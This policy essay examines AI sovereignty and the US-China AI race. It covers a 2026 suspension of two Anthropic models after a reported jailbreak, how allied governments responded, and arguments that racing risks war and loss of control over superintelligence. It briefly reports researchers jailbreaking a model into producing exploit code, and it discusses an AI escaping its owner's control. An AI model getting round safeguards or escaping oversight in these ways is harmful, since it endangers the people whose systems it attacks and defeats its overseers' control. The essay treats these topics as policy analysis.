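On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted institutions use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme a week before the release, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (Shin, 2026).

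According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

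Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had got Fable to find several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other public models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5.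 These were Anthropic's own tests, but the company says the Commerce Department's testing centre also judged Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The law was unsettled as well. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably used its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. He doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its members shared his doubt. Customers abroad still lost access to the models within hours.

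Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). This is strong evidence for the third premise, because Britain got that answer despite being a close ally whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to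 limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, concluded that a supposedly voluntary system of government review had become a form of licensing.

### How other governments responded

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also saw the controls as further proof that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The EU then had to ask the White House, as well as Anthropic, for access to the models.

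In South Korea, the order affected Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency, which had joined Glasswing about ten days earlier. Shin reports that they had their log-in details but had not yet started using the model. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, said countries should cooperate but also have their own capabilities for when things go wrong. Korean experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) wanted the country to use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage.

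Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, was worried instead about the three days in which the models had been available, which she said might have increased the risk to banks (*Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, Financial Services Agency of Japan, 2026). She did not think the suspension itself was necessarily a major problem, since Japan was still setting up its tests. If Washington was going to control who learned what, she wanted Japan to deal with its dependence by getting terms as good as any other country's.

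The order also hurt the American plan to sell allies complete packages of chips and models. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The damage was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still on sale, that open models were only months behind, and that European governments had not yet built the best American models deeply into their services. The withdrawal shows that the United States can and will cut off its allies without warning, but it provides much less evidence of how a long cut-off would harm a country that had come to rely on such models. Anthropic's American customers lost access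 too, so although a domestic model protects a country from foreign governments, its own government can still cut users off.

### China's drive for self-reliance

China had been preparing for a cut-off for years. Since late 2025 it has required chipmakers that add capacity to use at least 50% Chinese-made equipment, according to Späth. A team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen has reverse-engineered the company's most advanced machine, though as of June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Meanwhile, Chinese factories use combinations of older machines instead, which is less reliable and more expensive, but the state can cover the extra cost.

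China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Späth cites a forecast that the country's data centre capacity will grow from 10.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 28.9 in 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. There is a separate dispute about how far American controls still hold back China's own chips.

China also supplies AI models to other countries, and it may start to restrict access to them. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. American models such as Mythos had made Beijing more anxious to protect its own. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) adds that Beijing was considering controls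 on model weights (the trained parameters), training data and chip designs.

Later that month Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. Some listeners took this as a promise to keep releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. If Beijing did restrict exports, other countries would not get the next Chinese models.

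### Programmes in Europe and the middle powers

The EU had published its main plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the withdrawal. The package aims for about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

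Nolan reports that the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. A related €20 billion scheme for AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) has been delayed repeatedly.

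Even the full sum, spread evenly, comes to about $49 billion a year for all five fields, which is modest by American standards. Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, and AI Frontiers observes that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

South Korea has more of the necessary industry at home. Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* describes a national programme in which the government picked five teams to build models, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It also has Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's main makers of memory chips, so it can offer American AI companies something they need.

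India has a larger market and less hardware. Its state-backed IndiaAI Mission has secured more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models. The government has chosen 12 companies to develop Indian models, according to Outlook Business. Sarvam, one of the leading contenders, was seeking about $300 million from investors. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computing cluster, so Sarvam's whole funding round would cover about a week's rent. After the June order, some Indians proposed a state fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, and others wanted to rely on open-source and Chinese models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports.

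The United Arab Emirates has taken another route. It plans a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, almost half of what all of China had in 2025. Several of the large American cloud companies will run their services there. The Emirates will have the buildings and the electricity on their own soil, but the US government will still have authority over much of the technology inside. The arrangement gives the Emirates bargaining power, because American companies would lose a great deal if the relationship broke down.

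Some governments simply pay for access to AI. Thailand is spending 1.6 billion baht (about $50 million) to give five million citizens a year's access to premium AI tools.

### Managed dependence

Späth disputes the fourth premise, that a country can buy enough control. He defines AI sovereignty as autonomous control over every layer of the stack, and argues that almost no state can achieve it however much it spends. Besides Taiwan's hold on chipmaking, he notes that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. He expects this ranking to hold because American companies are also building the most new compute. Perhaps fewer than 1,000 people know how to develop frontier models, and training such a person takes about a decade.

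He concludes that states outside the United States and China are choosing between kinds of dependence. They can decide which layers to secure and which to concede, use several suppliers, and negotiate terms. He also thinks they don't need frontier models of their own and are mistaken to pursue them. Developers of open models have tended to catch up with the closed frontier within three to six months, partly through distillation, and the difference is negligible for most purposes a government has in mind.

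This argument is convincing against anyone who wants a country to make everything at home. It is weaker against technological sovereignty as Edler and colleagues define it, which already allows for imports. The main disagreement is over whether a state can manage its dependence on imports well enough to be safe.

Negotiated terms look weak after June. A contract with Anthropic did not help the Korean companies, and Britain's alliance did not win it an exemption. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo based partly on an expert workshop held five days after the withdrawal, reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It says that without trust, a country needs something the supplier would miss, such as minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable data.

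Such leverage has limits. The Carnegie and Stanford researchers warn that a country may be able to use it only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Two countries can also have leverage over each other, as the Netherlands and the United States do with ASML. China has a firmer hold over rare earths, metals used in electronics, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply and does not depend on the United States to do so.

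Using several suppliers has a better record. European companies that lost Fable could switch to GPT-5.5 or to an open model the same week. They could not have done so if Washington had restricted every leading American developer at once and Beijing had closed its models. Keeping a copy of a good open model on domestic computers costs little and would protect against that situation, though the model will slowly go out of date.

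### A third option

Some middle powers hope to avoid choosing between American and Chinese technology by building an alternative together. The Carnegie and Stanford memo calls this a "third stack", made up of open-source models and hardware from various suppliers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers suggests a precedent in the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments paid for jointly because none could easily have afforded it alone.

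Pooling resources would help with the cost of a shared model. If its weights were open, members would also have more control, because each could keep its own copy and continue using it even if it fell out with the others.

But the plan depends on governments buying together, and each would be tempted to leave for a better private deal. According to the memo, Washington might see a third stack as a threat to its security and offer such deals to break up the coalition. A shared model would also need chips, and most of the best would still come from American designers and a Taiwanese factory. Members who started with Chinese open models to save money would rely on Beijing to keep publishing them.

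An open model that is a few months behind is good enough for translating documents or answering questions about taxes, but it may not be good enough for cyberdefence, where an attacker with a newer model can find weaknesses that the defender's model misses. Glasswing existed for cyberdefence, so the third option is weakest at replacing what Korea and Japan stood to lose in June. Members might still need guaranteed access to American frontier models for a few tasks. The memo suggests that Washington could grant it in return for safety commitments, but that again raises the question of whether anyone would trust the guarantee.

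### Whether sovereignty speeds up the frontier

Most national AI programmes build models that trail the leading ones. The Carnegie and Stanford researchers find that these programmes tend to aim for cheaper models in languages that the big developers serve poorly. Singapore's regional model, Sea-Lion, for example, is far less capable than the leading models. Such programmes put little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to move faster, but they may add to the number of open models whose safeguards users can remove.

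China is the main exception, because in pursuing independence it funds developers who compete near the frontier. American policy can strengthen those developers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The search for leverage may speed up frontier AI development more than building national models does. AI Frontiers advises Europe to build data centres quickly and offer them to leading American companies, which are short of compute, so that those companies come to depend on Europe. The Emirates are doing much the same. If this works, the host country becomes harder to cut off, and frontier developers get more compute for training. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, favours small, efficient models that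 need less electricity. A government that followed her approach would add far less to the race.

Sovereignty also changes what governments worry about. The Carnegie and Stanford researchers found that debates about sovereignty rarely deal with large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases or out-of-control AI agents. People abroad discussed the June order mainly as an American "kill switch", although officials had said the reason for it was a possible cyber weapon. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, concluded that Britain had put too much weight on safety and too little on building competitive AI.

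## The case that the race itself is the danger

Supporters of an American lead and of national control both want their own country to be stronger, but critics of the race think even the winner could end up worse off than if nobody had raced. They argue that talk of a race helps to start one, that racing raises several dangers at once, and that an AI powerful enough to dominate the world may be too powerful for its owner to control.

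### How talk of a race can start one

A government cannot see a rival's intentions, so it judges them by the rival's speeches, budgets and trade rules. If Washington announces a race and restricts chip sales to win it, Beijing has reason to feel threatened and to spend more on its own chips and models. American officials can then cite that spending as proof that China was racing all along. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side wanted a race at the start.

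*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both talk of an AI race and a real one could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has since gone further, calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors.

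The article gives many examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that Chinese policymakers and business leaders also use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation.

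These examples show that the race story is useful to American companies, but there is less evidence that it changes what China does. Transformer recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses keep making each other harsher. But there Beijing is responding to the controls, and it would probably have done much the same if Washington had imposed them without talk of a race.

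A race can be real whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded in 2018 that talk of a race reflected real changes, including China's stated goal of leading the world in AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also accepts that the competition is real, but questions whether it has a single finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, the companies would keep racing even if politicians stopped talking about China, though they would lose one of their best arguments against regulation.

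### Three risks at once

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three risks that a country in an AI race faces: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from past arms races, but the third is new.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race, but that American talk and behaviour could push it to start. If that happened, the United States might lose a race it had provoked China into joining.

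An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Governments cannot count AI capability as they can planes and missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that a secret cyberattack had already disabled its defences. Faster, more automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. The greatest danger is that a state might attack because it feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

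Rendall and colleagues have doubts about that last danger. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres is a desperate step that might not work. But they also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it would be hard to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. They see only three ways to do it. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there is no need to race. The leader might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but that means the race is close and the leader has no time for safety. The long American lead that Amodei wants would rule out this third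 way.

A slowdown could also make war more likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how strong anyone is and governments can easily miscalculate, and that it may be safer to get through that period quickly. This would work only if AGI made the balance of power clearer, but Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree about how advanced AI affects that balance.

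A race makes losing control of AI more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. One careless project may also be enough to cause a disaster. If any one of several developers can release a dangerous system, the least cautious developer decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risk. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions.

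The 16.6% figure counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so most of it may have nothing to do with extinction. It also covers competition between companies as well as countries. The experts thought practical precautions would lower the chance to 10% or less, while the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would stay above 10%. They seem to regard racing as very dangerous but fairly responsive to precautions.

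### A prize too powerful to control

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would have to be true.

Such an AI would have to be able to defeat every other country's armed forces, including their nuclear deterrents and their own AI. It would also have to improve extremely fast, because gradual improvement would give other countries time to copy it, build their own or attack the project.

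An AI that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's army too. If it went from manageable to overwhelming very quickly, existing ways of controlling it might stop working, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be more likely, and more harmful, if the main reason for racing is correct, but they do not say how likely it is.

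Even an obedient superintelligence could endanger the country that won the race. The few people in charge of it, whether a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could stage a coup far more easily, which might end the democracy the country had raced to protect.

This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, but it does not apply to everyone who wants America to lead. The share of the world market that David Sacks wants does not require a superintelligence that can defeat armies. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

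Bauschard accuses Amodei of a related contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's case against a Chinese lead allows for both possibilities. But an American AI could also either escape or obey, and an obedient one should worry anyone who does not trust the American government with that much power.

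### The German bomb and the missile gap

Critics often cite two occasions when the United States raced against a rival that was not really racing.

The first is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a full-scale programme, partly because his advisers thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this and carried on. They tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

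The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) says the scientists were "surely right" to start work on the atomic bomb, given how little they knew. Hitler might have chosen to build one too, and a German bomb would have been terrible. But a project begun out of fear can outlive the reason for it. It can also help the next rival. Soviet spies stole American secrets, which let Moscow build its own bomb sooner.

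AI differs in that China really is building it and selling the results. It is less clear whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Learning that it isn't would not end the competition, because AI is useful for far more than weapons. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the US defence think tank CNAS, compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity. The United States could have cancelled the bomb without making its factories less productive, but giving up AI would make its economy less productive.

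The second case is the "missile gap". In late 1957 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force predicted 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A secret American estimate in 1961 put the count at four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones.

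The mistake arose partly because analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians took this as the number they would build. Some people also had reasons to believe the high figures. The Air Force benefited from a larger threat, John F. Kennedy used the gap in his presidential campaign, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

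The warning about interested parties applies well to AI, where the companies that describe the Chinese threat often want contracts or lighter regulation. The comparison is weaker for the numbers, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so outsiders know much more about Chinese AI than Americans knew about Soviet missiles in 1958. But outsiders cannot test what a company keeps secret, and a country can fake progress in AI more easily than it can fake a missile site.

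Sceptics can be wrong too. In 2022 the Bulletin's article mocked warnings of an "AI gap" with China and pointed to America's dominance in chips, research and talent. Less than three years later, DeepSeek's R1 had almost caught up with American models.

### Whether restraint only moves the danger

If one country holds back, another may build the same dangerous AI with less care. Katzke and Futerman, who are critics of the race, give an example that shows how strong this objection is. In it, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. An American government that thought these outcomes equally bad would choose to build.

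But if each country could be confident that the other would not build, neither would have to take either risk. The example therefore supports an agreement not to build and counts against stopping alone. How the two countries could verify such an agreement is a separate problem.

A country can also help on its own by researching safety and sharing what it learns, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make the other side's mistakes less likely, though it would not stop a race.

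Another objection is that critics understate the danger of an authoritarian lead. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could conquer the world and control its own people completely and permanently. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. They reply that an American project could also produce a dictator.

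That reply does not settle how much risk of extinction is worth taking to avoid Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call his position extreme and say their argument does not depend on it, because cooperation would avoid both dangers. But if cooperation failed, governments would have to choose between them.

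### Slowing down or banning superintelligence

People who accept these arguments disagree about what to do. Some, such as Amodei, want only a slowdown. Others want a ban on superintelligence until its builders can show that it is safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has called for both. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and received more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

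The case for a ban follows from the argument about control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one two years later is no safer unless someone learns how in that time. A slowdown relies on that happening, whereas a ban would prohibit building a superintelligence until someone has learned how, however long that takes, while still allowing other AI development.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Support might be lower if people expected China to keep developing it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raises this objection and notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of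 investment.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, use a formal model to argue that a ban could still serve each country's own interests. Both sides would want one if they thought that losing control would harm them much more than winning would benefit them. But if only the leader thinks so, it may stop while the country behind it sees a chance to overtake. The researchers concede that the room for a ban looks limited now, though they think it is growing as more people fear a loss of control.

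A ban also needs a definition of superintelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. American lawmakers would have to be especially careful, because federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Rendall and colleagues warn that as methods improve, developers will probably need less compute to build a superintelligence, and eventually ordinary, widely available hardware may be enough. A ban enforced by monitoring large data centres would then miss the projects it was meant to stop.

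## Are the United States and China racing for the same prize?

The danger of the race depends on what each side wants and how long an advantage would last. If China mainly wants cheap AI in its factories, the United States loses little by moving carefully. If both want superintelligence, and the first to build it would gain a permanent advantage, neither can safely slow down alone.

### What each country wants

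The US government wants American technology used around the world, but American developers compete mainly on capability and spend heavily on it. Meta alone plans to invest more in 2026 than China's four largest internet companies combined have committed to spend on AI infrastructure by 2027.

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI. The State Council's AI+ guideline of August 2025 calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Anthropic notes that Beijing also stresses "embodied intelligence", or AI that controls robots and other machines. Automation is already lowering some production costs. Späth describes a factory in Xi'an where the carmaker BYD runs about 97% of operations automatically, and cites an analysis that found a BYD car costs 15% less to make than a comparable Tesla built in Shanghai. That saving comes from robots and automated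 warehouses, which can run without the world's best language model.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry. These constraints make China's aims hard to infer, because a company short of chips has to build efficient models whatever its goals. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), similarly contrasts American developers, who use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese developers, who may give up some performance for efficiency.

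Cheap open-weight models may also be a way to make other countries dependent on China. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called them a deliberate Chinese strategy to do this, and said China had begun to profit from it. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are already starting to withhold their best models from release. Members of Congress and a competing company both have reasons to see a plan here, but a business could give away a product to win customers and charge them later without any government direction.

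Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, as American companies do. Alibaba has a plan for superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers have also complained that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind, which suggests that they want more than efficient models. Companies have a commercial reason to promise superintelligence, though, because it attracts investors in both countries. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence its goal.

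If Chinese developers got many more chips and used most of them to train bigger models, that would suggest they train smaller models now because they lack chips, not because they prefer to. Using most of the new chips to serve factories and customers would suggest the opposite.

### How a short lead could last

Even if both countries want the most capable AI, coming first matters much more if the lead lasts. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, but "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people, is not yet possible. Anthropic and many China hawks think full self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage, and that the United States has only a short time to secure it. Rhodium contrasts them with Jensen Huang and others who regard self-improvement as another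 step in normal AI development.

Self-improvement does not make a lead permanent by itself. Suppose a Chinese developer follows the same path as an American one, six months behind. AI speeds up the American developer's research first, so its advantage in ability grows. Six months later, the Chinese developer reaches the same level of AI and gets the same boost. The lag is still six months, although both now make more progress in six months than before. If progress later levels off, the Chinese developer catches up.

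The lead will last only if something stops the follower from repeating the leader's steps, or at least slows it down. A shortage of compute could do this, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Segal thinks middle powers will never catch up if AI can improve itself and continues to need huge amounts of compute and money. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to hold its rival back, for instance by sabotaging the rival's data centres. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

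### How followers catch up

Diffusion, the spread of AI knowledge from leaders to followers, makes a lead harder to keep. A follower knows which goals are achievable and can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. It can also train on the outputs of the leader's models, hire the leader's staff or steal its secrets. Segal writes that China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, so many people who know American methods could take them to China.

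Open models keep catching up with the leading models, a pattern Späth calls a "rubber-band dynamic". By the time they do, however, the leaders have usually moved ahead. Diffusion has kept the lag short but has not eliminated it.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. China could fall further behind if American developers used their best models only for their own research, because competitors would have no outputs from those models to copy. Developers will have more reason to do this as AI becomes more valuable for research.

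### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The closest look so far comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to study internal data on its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

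Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are still very uncertain how to interpret it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that a published report could spread enough knowledge to help a rival.

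The effect is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress was steady apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. One sign of the change is the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude, which *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts at 26%, up from less than 1%.

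METR also measures the "time horizon" of public models, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks.

Progress is less impressive on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Models are also improving at work that is harder to score, but if people still have to choose the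 direction of research, how fast they can do so will limit self-improvement.

AI also performs worse at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. That is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of ordinary work, though AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do a whole project alone.

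### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. The Chinese models it has scored trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

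Estimates of China's lag behind the United States differ partly because of how analysts calculate it. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that analysts can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, which makes the lag too long or too short, or they can fit smooth curves to both countries' scores.

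Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index since January 2026, and it put the lag at four months. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take almost seven months. A recent burst of progress at the frontier would explain the difference.

Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. But by 8 December, Huxiu reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, up from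 a gap of 4 points in January.

Artificial Analysis had changed its test in the meantime. The test now gives more weight to complex tasks for AI agents and to unpublished questions, which are harder for developers to train for. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

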